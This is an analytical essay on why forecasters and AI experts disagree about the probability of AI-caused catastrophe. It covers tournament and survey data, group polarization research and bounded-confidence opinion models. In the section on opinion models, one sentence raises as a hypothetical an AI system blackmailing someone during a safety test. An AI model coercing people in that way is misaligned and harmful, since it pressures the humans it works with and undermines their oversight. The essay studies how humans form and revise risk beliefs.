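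Many others also gave very small estimates. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for existential risk, was pressed for an estimate and put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Readers of the forum LessWrong were incredulous, but this estimate would not have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the tournament's superforecasters. The median superforecaster's estimate was 19,000 times Thorstad's, while the median AI expert's was only eight times the median superforecaster's.

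The 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, with no obvious gap between a calm group and a worried one. Two outliers gave much smaller numbers. The 15 general existential-risk experts, who study all kinds of threats to humanity, gave the most closely grouped estimates, which differed by one or two orders of magnitude.

The range of answers is a poor way to compare these groups, because a group of 88 is more likely than a group of 15 to include someone with an extreme view. The 95% confidence intervals that Grace and colleagues quote for each group's median allow a better comparison. These intervals measure uncertainty about the median rather than the spread of answers, and they can be narrow even when people disagree widely. But they come from resampling each group's own answers, so their ends lie close to the answers of particular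 people. For the group of 88, these are roughly the 35th and 54th answers when ranked in order.

| Group | Median | Interval for the median | People it roughly covers | Implied standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% | Middle 20 | 3.7 |
| 29 AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% | Middle 11 | 3.5 |
| 15 general existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% | Middle 9 | 1.5 |

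The last column assumes that the log-odds follow a bell curve and is only a rough guide. Even so, the estimates of the middle 20 superforecasters, fewer than a quarter of the group, span a factor of 7.5. That range is nearly as large as the gap between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the CPC. The two medians are 2.1 log-odds units apart, so whether someone was a superforecaster or an AI expert accounts for about 6% of the variance in log-odds, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The groups differ, but knowing a person's group helps little in guessing their estimate.

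The general existential-risk experts agreed with one another about as closely as the people at the Summit on Existential Security, whose answers fitted a curve with a standard deviation of 1.35 units. On this scale, people who work on existential risk agree more closely than the superforecasters who doubt it. In percentage points, however, the superforecasters agree more closely, because about 60% of them gave answers between 0% and 0.75%.

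The optimists' estimates are therefore close together in percentage points but not in log-odds. Two superforecasters' estimates of 1% and one in 100 billion are both below a few percent, but in log-odds they are more than twice as far apart as 1% and 99%.

### Do the tiny numbers mean anything?

Much of the disagreement among people who give tiny numbers could come from how they turn "almost certainly not" into a figure. In an experiment the institute ran on the general public, one group gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. Another group answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and the median was one in 30 million, about six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee thought tournament participants would be less susceptible, since the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working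 with probabilities. That seems likely, but the format could still shift their answers by several orders of magnitude.

The superforecasters' answers about nuclear war suggest that their disagreement about AI is partly real. Their median probability of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.074%, lower than their median for AI, so if imprecision with small numbers explained the disagreement, the nuclear answers should have been at least as scattered. They were less scattered. Apart from one answer of one in a trillion, they formed a rough bell curve around one in a thousand on a logarithmic scale.

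The arguments in the tournament may also explain why low estimates differ so much. Sceptics listed obstacles that an AI would have to overcome to kill nearly everyone. They argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that millions live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack. If a forecaster thinks an AI would have to overcome five such obstacles, and gives it a 30% chance at each one after it has overcome the earlier ones, the total probability is 0.24%, close to the superforecasters' median. A forecaster who puts each chance at 10% gets 0.001%. The two differ by a factor of three on each obstacle but by a factor of 243 on the final estimate.

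Sceptics can think about AI risk in similar ways even when their estimates differ. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, research led by the economist Ezra Karger found that sceptics tend to expect gradual change and to consider the world resilient, while worried experts expect more abrupt shifts. Some of this outlook extends beyond AI, as tournament participants who gave low estimates for AI also tended to give low ones for biological and nuclear threats.

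### Four months of argument

The institute found that discussion narrowed these differences very little within teams, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views.

Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it makes more sense if people were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast. They point out that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term. The overestimate suggests a blind spot. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker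 evidence of bias, because an unbiased person who expects AI to stay manageable until it becomes very powerful would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The format may also have prevented persuasion. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled written threads in which feedback often took more than a week. One, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The tournament is therefore better evidence about exchanging written arguments with strangers than about working alongside colleagues for years.

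Superforecasters were better than the experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar suggests this could be because they are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If so, they knew roughly what their peers thought and still kept estimates that differed by orders of magnitude.

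People who predicted others' answers well also tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth at predicting others' answers, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This may not be a good reason to trust the lower estimates, because the expert figure comes from five people and skill at predicting other people's opinions may have nothing to do with judging what AI will do by 2100.

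### Short-term accuracy

If one side had a better track record, the other would have a reason to change its estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, and the institute found no meaningful link among the experts alone.

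This is a limited test, because many of the 38 questions were about topics such as the price of green hydrogen. The experts did better on the AI questions, though both groups underestimated the speed of progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

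Superforecasters who accept that they underestimated AI progress should probably raise their estimates of the risk, but perhaps not by much, because their median estimate was only 1% even when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. For most of them, doubts about whether powerful AI would kill everyone mattered at least as much as doubts about when it would arrive.

The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect much the same events over the next few years, those events will rarely strongly favour one side over the other, so the disagreement can persist despite a lot of new evidence.

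### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its numbers are old. More recent ones come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The estimates quoted earlier for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people come from Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's later post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), adds the experts' estimates made without any assumption about the speed of progress.

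| Assumption about AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are medians, and the institute's summary doesn't include the spread of answers. A median of 5% could come from a panel where nearly everyone answers between 3% and 8%, or from one where half the members answer 0.01% and most of the others answer 40%.

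Evidence from earlier waves makes close agreement unlikely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) divided the variation in experts' forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expressed and the disagreement between experts. Across all questions, each accounted for about half of the variation. Those questions covered many subjects, however, and the share due to disagreement could be higher or lower for catastrophe.

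In their written reasons for Wave 9, the experts also disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt.

The median expert's 5% is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave for nearly the same event in the 2022 tournament. The institute recruited the two groups separately, and the tournament's figure came from only 30 people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

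Superforecasters think some kinds of harm from AI are likely. In Wave 9, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Someone who expects AI to cause serious accidents can still think human extinction very unlikely, which a label such as "optimist" hides.

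The institute also collected forecasts from four AI models in September 2026. Their estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ran from 1.5% to 7.5%, much closer together than those of the human forecasters in the tournament. As with the models Kauk tested, the estimates may be similar partly because the models were trained on similar text.

### Machine-learning researchers

Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 authors gives the best picture of opinion among people who build AI systems but don't necessarily work on safety. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, but respondents answered it two years earlier. All of them answered the question mentioned earlier about five long-run outcomes, which ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The question assumed that machines can do every task better and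 more cheaply than people.

The median estimate for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 42% of respondents gave it less than 5%, another 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more. Since the middle group contributes at least one percentage point to the mean, the most worried 38% must have averaged about 21% or less. This looks like one large group of fairly low estimates with a tail of higher ones. A few respondents may be nearly certain of the worst outcome, but they can't be a large camp.

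The survey can also be used to test whether optimists agree when they aren't selected for a low catastrophe estimate. Grace and colleagues counted respondents as net optimists if they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 68% did. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So they disagree about whether the risk reaches 5%, and many of them would not fit in a camp that puts it below a few percent.

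People can dismiss public fears about AI and still give catastrophe more than a tiny chance. In a subset of 671 respondents, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet most respondents overall gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

These estimates also depend on the question format. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%, compared with 9% for the "extremely bad" category. That category should include those events, so a consistent group would have given it at least 16.2%. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably leads people to give each a moderate share, and makes it awkward to enter a one-in-a-million chance. Respondents with very low or very high estimates may therefore look more moderate than they are.

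The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, but high estimates became less common between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The field's estimates narrowed, but this is not evidence that researchers persuaded one another to agree, because each survey drew a new sample and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two.

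Opinion has probably moved since 2023. That year, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic than the current speed or a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, and support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, but the newer result is a good reason not to treat the 2023 median as current.

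### Sceptics who won't give a number

All of these results come from people willing to answer, but many sceptics object to estimating the probability of catastrophe at all. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) describes doing so as a temptation to "just make up a number". Shendruk calls p(doom) a statistic without data behind it that distracts from what is really going on.

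Some sceptics who decline to give a probability still indicate roughly how likely they think catastrophe is. LeCun has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid, which would put it below about one in a million this century. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, calls extinction "pretty unlikely" but thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 is fairly high. "Pretty unlikely" could mean 5% or 0.01%, so his estimate of extinction risk may be as far from LeCun's as many sceptics' estimates are from those of worried experts.

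It would also be a mistake to record every refusal as a very low estimate, since a person may refuse because they think no evidence could support any particular number. Counting such people as optimists would make that camp look larger and more united than it is, though leaving them out hides any disagreement they have.

Researchers could learn more by asking these sceptics for comparisons, such as whether AI or an asteroid is more likely to end humanity, or by asking what they would pay to reduce the risk. The tournament's organisers tried the second approach, asking participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on prevention, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons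 and the second most to AI in their final answers.

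## What does group polarization theory predict?

Jan Kulveit's warning that the Summit on Existential Security could be an echo chamber reflects a common suspicion that people who talk mostly to one another end up with similar and rather extreme opinions. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s as group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme in the view they already lean towards when they discuss it. The name is a little misleading because it describes a change within one group, whereas most measures of polarization compare several groups.

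### From risky choices to political opinions

The research began with questions about risk in 1961, when James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave management students a series of dilemmas. In one, they had to decide how likely it should be that a company would prove financially sound before someone took a chance on it. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, reports that twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk after discussion than their members had typically accepted alone. The students' private opinions also shifted toward more risk.

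Psychologists called this the risky shift until they found questions that reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Stoner's groups had moved furthest on questions where their members already leaned strongly towards risk, and hardly at all where they started near the middle. Discussion seemed to amplify members' initial leaning, whether towards risk or caution.

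In 1969 the social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding from risky choices to opinions. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes how their participants rated their opinions alone and then discussed them as a group to reach agreement. French participants became more critical of the United States and its motives for giving economic aid. According to a reference entry by EBSCO, a publisher of research databases, Moscovici and Zavalloni also found polarization likely whenever a subject involves people personally, as the question of whether AI will kill everyone presumably does.

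Sunstein applied the idea to juries, courts and political parties after finding almost no discussion of it outside psychology. He distinguishes two effects that experimenters often treat as one. A group that has to reach a joint decision may choose something more extreme than its typical member wanted, and the members' private opinions may also become more extreme. Usually both happen, but one can happen without the other. For example, an organisation could publish an alarming official statement while its employees' own catastrophe estimates did not change.

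### Why discussion would move people outward

One explanation is that members of a group that leans one way know more arguments for that side, so each member mostly hears new reasons to lean further. Suppose three colleagues begin at even odds of catastrophe, and each knows four arguments that the other two haven't heard. An argument for danger doubles a person's odds, and an argument for safety halves them.

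| | Arguments for danger | Arguments for safety | Odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | 4 | 0 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Second colleague | 3 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Third colleague | 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| All three, after sharing | 9 | 3 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

All three end up in exact agreement and more worried than the most worried of them was at the start, though nobody gave in to pressure. Sunstein considers it entirely rational to change one's mind in this way, but it may still mislead people. If arguments for danger also outnumber those against it three to one in the wider world, the colleagues have learned something about AI. But if those arguments are evenly balanced, and the three met because each had happened to hear the worrying ones, their increased worry reflects who joined the group rather than how dangerous AI is.

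This mechanism should also stop working once everybody knows every argument, because discussion then adds no new ones. Newcomers should therefore shift a lot, while colleagues who have argued about the subject for years should shift only a little.

The other main explanation is social comparison. People want to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them, so they try to hold the kind of position their group values. They can't tell which position that is until the others reveal their views. Suppose a group regards worry about AI as a sign of clear thinking. Its three members put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, 70% and 80%, and each assumes they are more worried than the rest. When they compare numbers, the person at 60% learns they are the least worried and moves to 75%. This raises the average from 70% to 75%, so the person at 70% is now below average and has a reason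 to move up too. If the members had simply conformed to the original average, they would all have ended up at 70%.

Learning what other people think, without discussion, produces a shift towards risk about half as large as discussion does. This is consistent with social comparison, but Sunstein points out that it isn't proof, because a colleague's opinion is also information. Someone who hears that a careful colleague estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe may reasonably infer that the colleague knows something they don't.

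At least two other processes may contribute. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (Sunstein, 2002) adds that people grow more confident when they find that others agree with them, and that more confident people hold more extreme views. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) found support in two studies for the idea that part of the shift comes from people repeating their own opinion. A researcher who states their p(doom) in repeated interviews might therefore move toward a more extreme estimate without hearing any new arguments.

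Psychologists have disagreed about which explanation matters most. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments are enough to cause polarization, against critics who thought they mainly assist social comparison. According to *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, a group split into two equal and opposed halves can test the two explanations. The halves should move apart if comparison drives the change, but converge if arguments do, because each half hears plenty of reasons for the opposite view. Sunstein reports that such groups tend to converge if their members are somewhat flexible, which supports the explanation based on arguments. However, he also cites an experiment on giving up money for fairness that supported social influence and found no support for arguments. Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions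 that depend on the question.

### Moving outward and drawing together

Group polarization theory predicts that a group's average view will become more extreme in the direction it already leaned, and that its members' views will draw together. The first effect widens the gap between camps. Sunstein notes that two groups that start close together, one leaning slightly for a proposal and the other slightly against, can end up very far apart if their members talk only among themselves. The second effect increases agreement within a camp, and it could happen around any number, including the group's original average.

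When a group's average estimate moves toward 0% or 100%, its members can appear to converge because the scale leaves less room for their estimates to differ. The standard deviation can be as large as 50 percentage points when the average is 50%, if half the members say 0% and half say 100%. It can't exceed 22 points at an average of 95%, or 10 points at 99%. A camp near certainty will therefore look fairly united in percentage points whether or not its members have influenced one another.

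Log-odds have no such ceiling, so they can give the opposite answer. Suppose three people with estimates of 60%, 80% and 95% talk and move to 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Their standard deviation falls from 14 points to 4, but in log-odds it rises from 1.0 to 1.9. The group has become more extreme on both scales but has converged only in percentage points. Most experiments on group polarization measure how strongly people agree with a statement on a scale with fixed ends, so their findings about shrinking diversity apply more naturally to percentage points than to log-odds.

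### Sixty-three people in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) reports the best-known political test, an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Some lived in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others in Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They met in small groups with people from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately, tried to agree on an answer as a group, and then recorded their private opinions again.

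The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. The division between the two cities grew significantly, though people from one never spoke to people from the other. Members of each group also came to agree more closely. In the published version, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report that even people's anonymous statements became more extreme and more alike, although anyone who had only pretended to agree could have gone back to their old opinion there.

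Both predictions came true, but the sample of 63 people is small, and it is effectively smaller because members of a discussion group influence one another. One forceful speaker can shift half a dozen answers at once. Participants gave their second set of answers right after the discussion, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

Part of the fall in diversity might have happened without discussion. *Beyond Polarization (2026)* compared people who deliberated with a control group that only answered the same questions twice. Answering again generally reduced the variance of opinions. Deliberation itself raised the variance on some issues and lowered it on others. To show that colleagues have converged because they talk, a researcher would therefore need to compare them with people who gave estimates just as often but didn't discuss them.

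### Why Deliberative Polls found so little

A much larger body of evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, events at which a random sample of a population discusses public policy in small groups. Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 of these events in *Deliberative Distortions?*. The events took place in Britain, the United States, Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union, and involved 5,736 people in 372 groups. Because each group discussed several issues, the data contain 2,601 group-issue pairs.

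For each pair, Luskin and colleagues calculated how much the standard deviation of the group's attitudes fell, which they call homogenization, and how far the group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale. If social pressure dominated these discussions, both numbers should be clearly positive in most pairs.

| | Share of pairs | Average change on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Members drew together | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 1.3 points |
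| Average moved outward | 45.4% | Average moved 2.2 points towards the middle |

Members drew together more often than they drew apart, and groups became more moderate, but both effects were tiny. In a group of 20 with a standard deviation of 24.5 points, one person moving from 20 to 30 and another from 100 to 90 would reduce the standard deviation to 23.0, a larger drop than the average. Some of the average drop may come from people answering twice, as in the control group of *Beyond Polarization*.

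The effects were small even though the typical participant moved about 20 points on the 100-point scale, because participants moved in different directions.

Luskin and colleagues think that discussion can have two kinds of effect. Social dynamics, such as the wish for approval, make people's views more alike and more extreme. Weighing the merits of a question moves people towards what they would believe with unlimited time and information, which could be in any direction. Someone who has absorbed one-sided news may become more moderate, while someone who gave a lukewarm answer because they had never thought about the subject may reasonably become more extreme. Similarly, if a person who knows nothing about AI puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then moves to 1% or 40% after studying it, the shift alone is not a sign of distortion.

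The Colorado result and the Deliberative Polls conflict less than they seem to, because their conditions were very different. Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random, so each group contains a range of opinions. Participants receive balanced briefing materials and question panels of experts. The organisers don't ask for a decision or consensus, and they firmly discourage votes and shows of hands. In Colorado, people sat with others from a city of similar politics and tried to agree on a joint answer. Sunstein himself noted in 2000 that Deliberative Polls don't systematically polarize, and he attributed this to their unusual setting.

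*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection (2026)* varied group membership more directly. It measured how far people's opinions were from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3, before and after group discussion. In groups where everyone leaned the same way, the average rose from 2.08 to 2.39, about a third of the remaining distance to the maximum. In groups with both sides present, it went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change small enough to be chance, so hearing opponents did not make people more extreme or more moderate overall.

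Like-minded groups don't always polarize. *The Empty Chair (2025)* cites recent work in which suitably structured discussions made such groups less extreme. An AI safety organisation that regularly assigns someone to argue for low risk might therefore avoid much of this polarization, even if everyone it hires is worried about AI risk.

Most AI organisations resemble the Colorado groups more than a Deliberative Poll. Their members chose to join, tend to read the same material, and often state their positions in front of colleagues. Sunstein says a shared identity strengthens polarization, and extreme shifts in opinion are more likely when like-minded people meet regularly without sustained exposure to competing views. But AI researchers also read their opponents online, and their employers rarely ask them to agree on a probability.

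### Which way would each camp move?

The theory clearly predicts that the two extreme camps will become more extreme. People around MIRI who start at 90% should move towards 99%, and sceptics who start at 1% should move towards 0.1%. These shifts are almost equal in log-odds, but MIRI's would be ten times as large in percentage points.

The prediction for sceptics also assumes that they form a group. Group polarization happens among people who talk to one another, and it weakens or disappears if they don't feel they share an identity. A French computer scientist, an American columnist and a superforecaster may all put the risk below 1% without ever having met.

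Discussion could either raise or lower the estimate of a camp centred on 20%. In these experiments, "extreme" means far from the middle of whatever scale the experimenter presents. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 20% is below the middle, so discussion should lower the camp's estimate. But its members may compare themselves with the public, whose median estimate was 5% in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. By that comparison 20% is high, and discussion should raise it. The predicted direction could also depend on a survey's wording, since members of this camp would disagree that AI will probably destroy humanity but strongly agree that it poses a serious risk of doing so.

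The ambiguity is easy to see in a variant of the theory, which holds that people conform to the most typical member of their group, and that typical members are close to their own group and far from rival ones. One way to measure typicality is to divide a person's average distance from the rival group by their average distance from the other members of their own. For example, four lab researchers might put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

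| Researcher's estimate | Score if the rivals are at 95% | Score if the rivals are at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 2.0 |

If these researchers see themselves mainly as disagreeing with MIRI, the most typical member is the one at 20%, and the group's average should drift down from 25%. If they see themselves as disagreeing with sceptics, the most typical member is the one at 30%, and the average should drift up. Sunstein thinks this variant raises many questions and works best where people can easily tell who belongs to which group.

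The camp's average might also stay the same. A group in the middle has reason to discuss arguments from both sides, and the mixed groups in the 2026 experiment barely moved. A rise, a fall and no change each fit some version of the theory, so none would be good evidence for it unless a researcher had specified the reference point beforehand. The prediction that members' estimates will converge doesn't depend on the reference point, so it is a fairer test for this camp.

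Staff polls give that prediction limited support at best. Conjecture's employees worked for the same small company and still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction in 2023, although nobody knows how much they disagreed when they joined.

### Listening only to people nearby

Group polarization theory starts with like-minded groups and doesn't explain where they come from. Mathematicians and philosophers have studied how separate groups could form out of one wide spread of opinion. In the best-known model, from Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), people take others seriously only if those others' opinions aren't too different from their own.

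Everyone holds an opinion that is a number, and everyone has the same tolerance, ε. In each round, all of them simultaneously replace their opinion with the average of every opinion within ε of their own, including their own. If xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, and Nᵢ(t) is the number of people within reach, the rule is

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 ÷ Nᵢ(t)) × Σ xⱼ(t), over every person j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

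Here is the rule applied to seven invented catastrophe estimates with a tolerance of 20 percentage points. People whose estimates differ by exactly 20 points count as within reach.

| Starting estimate | Estimates within reach | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2, 5, 15 | 7.3% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 2, 5, 15, 25 | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| 15% | 2, 5, 15, 25, 35 | 16.4% | 16.1% |
| 25% | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20.0% | 16.1% |
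| 35% | 15, 25, 35 | 25.0% | 16.1% |
| 80% | 80, 95 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 80, 95 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

At the start, the people at 2% and 35% ignore each other, but both listen to the person at 15%. After one round, the lower five are between 7.3% and 25%, close enough that they all listen to one another. In the second round they average the same five numbers and agree exactly. The upper two already agreed after the first round. Nothing changes after the second round because the two camps are 71 points apart, too far apart to listen to each other.

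The estimates within each camp are now identical, but the standard deviation of all seven has fallen only from 34 points to 32. About 89% of the original variance was between the lower five estimates and the upper two, and the averaging left that part almost unchanged. The overall standard deviation therefore barely reflects the loss of disagreement within the camps. The CPC, calculated with the final camps as the groups, rises from 0.89 to 1.

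The averages of the two camps hardly moved either. The lower five went from 16.4% to 16.1%, and the upper pair stayed at 87.5%. Group polarization theory predicts both convergence and movement outward, so the model produces only the first of the two predicted effects.

### What the tolerance decides

A small change in the tolerance can turn two camps into one. With a tolerance of 44 points, the seven people still form two camps, at 16.4% and 87.5%. With a tolerance of 45, the person at 35% also takes the person at 80% into account, and that one link is enough to bring all seven to agree on about 34% after four rounds. With a tolerance of 10, the lower five still reach agreement, after six rounds, but the people at 80% and 95% ignore everyone else and keep their original estimates.

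The result also depends on the scale people use to judge closeness. If they use log-odds and tolerate a difference of one unit, 2% and 5% count as close but 5% and 15% do not. The people at 2% and 5% settle on about 3%, the three in the middle settle on about 24%, and the people at 80% and 95% keep their estimates. The same seven estimates can end in one, two, three or four positions, depending on which estimates people treat as close, and nobody has measured this for AI researchers.

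Hegselmann and Krause ran the model with 625 random opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus. Hegselmann (2023) admits in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* that the transitions between these outcomes are chaotic, not smooth as he and Krause had described them. A group that reaches consensus at one tolerance can split at a larger one, so two camps in real data don't necessarily mean that people are unusually closed-minded.

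### What the model leaves out

In the model, people choose whom to listen to based only on their estimates. Members of a real camp also share an employer, friendships and a set of arguments. A MIRI researcher whose estimate is 35% would presumably still spend more time with colleagues whose estimates are 90% than with strangers whose estimates are 30%, but in the model the researcher would listen to the strangers.

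In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) also find the model's central mechanism unrealistic. In the model, people with the most extreme opinions are influenced only by people less extreme than themselves, so they move toward the middle, and camps form as opinions move in from the ends of the scale. Bramson and colleagues know of almost no evidence that real polarization works this way, and the experiments on like-minded groups found that average opinions became more extreme.

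Other models can reproduce group polarization by changing what happens when two people talk. In an averaging model, someone at 80% who listens to someone at 70% becomes less worried. *Opinion dynamics (2025)*, a review of the field, describes models with "directional updating", in which a message pushes listeners in its own direction regardless of where they stand. In these models, the person at 70% is also worried and offers reasons for worry, so the person at 80% becomes more worried, which is how the argument pool works.

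A stubborn member can also pull a camp toward an extreme, even when the others simply average their estimates with that member's. Suppose the person at 95% in the example never changes their mind. The person at 80% halves the remaining distance each time, moving to 87.5%, then 91.3%, then 93.1%. The upper camp ends up at 95% instead of 87.5%. Bramson and colleagues describe a related model in which a few very confident people start at each end of the scale. In one run, more than 98% of the moderates ended up at the same extreme. A near-certain founder could have a similar effect on an organisation if colleagues give the founder's estimate as much weight as their own.

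The original model's largest omission is new evidence. Hegselmann says in *Two-armed bandits versus Carnapian truth seekers and epistemic free riders* that people in the model may have formed their opinions through observation or experiment, but that "no signal from the external world" enters once they start exchanging them. The model therefore leaves out events such as the release of a new AI system or the success or failure of a safety method. A split is permanent under those conditions, because two camps that have stopped listening to each other have no other reason to change.

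Hegselmann and Krause (2006) added such a signal in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*. They proved that if everyone is drawn to the truth, however weakly, the whole group reaches consensus on it under fairly mild conditions. In the example, suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 30% and everyone moves a tenth of the way towards it after averaging in each round. The camps at 16.1% and 87.5% stay separate at first, but after 13 rounds they are less than 20 points apart, so they start listening to each other again and merge.

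The camps will converge only if the evidence moves everyone toward the same estimate. Nobody can observe the true probability of an AI catastrophe, and people disagree about what a given result implies. If an AI system blackmails someone in a safety test, one researcher may take it as proof that such systems are dangerous, and another as proof that testing works. If one camp thinks the evidence supports 10% and the other thinks it supports 90%, the evidence will keep their estimates apart.

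## Does discussion bring estimates together?

Few studies of AI risk have collected estimates from the same people more than once, which is necessary to find out whether discussion changes them. In the 2022 tournament, four months of written debate barely changed either side's estimates, and reading a short text did little to change the beliefs of the experts in Field's survey. The most thorough attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds.

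### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a format that avoided some of the tournament's problems. Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened in the online forum when it became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

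By the end, members of each group could list the other group's best arguments much as that group did itself, but their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly moved. The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried experts, start | Worried experts, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
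| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Range in log-odds | 17.2 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

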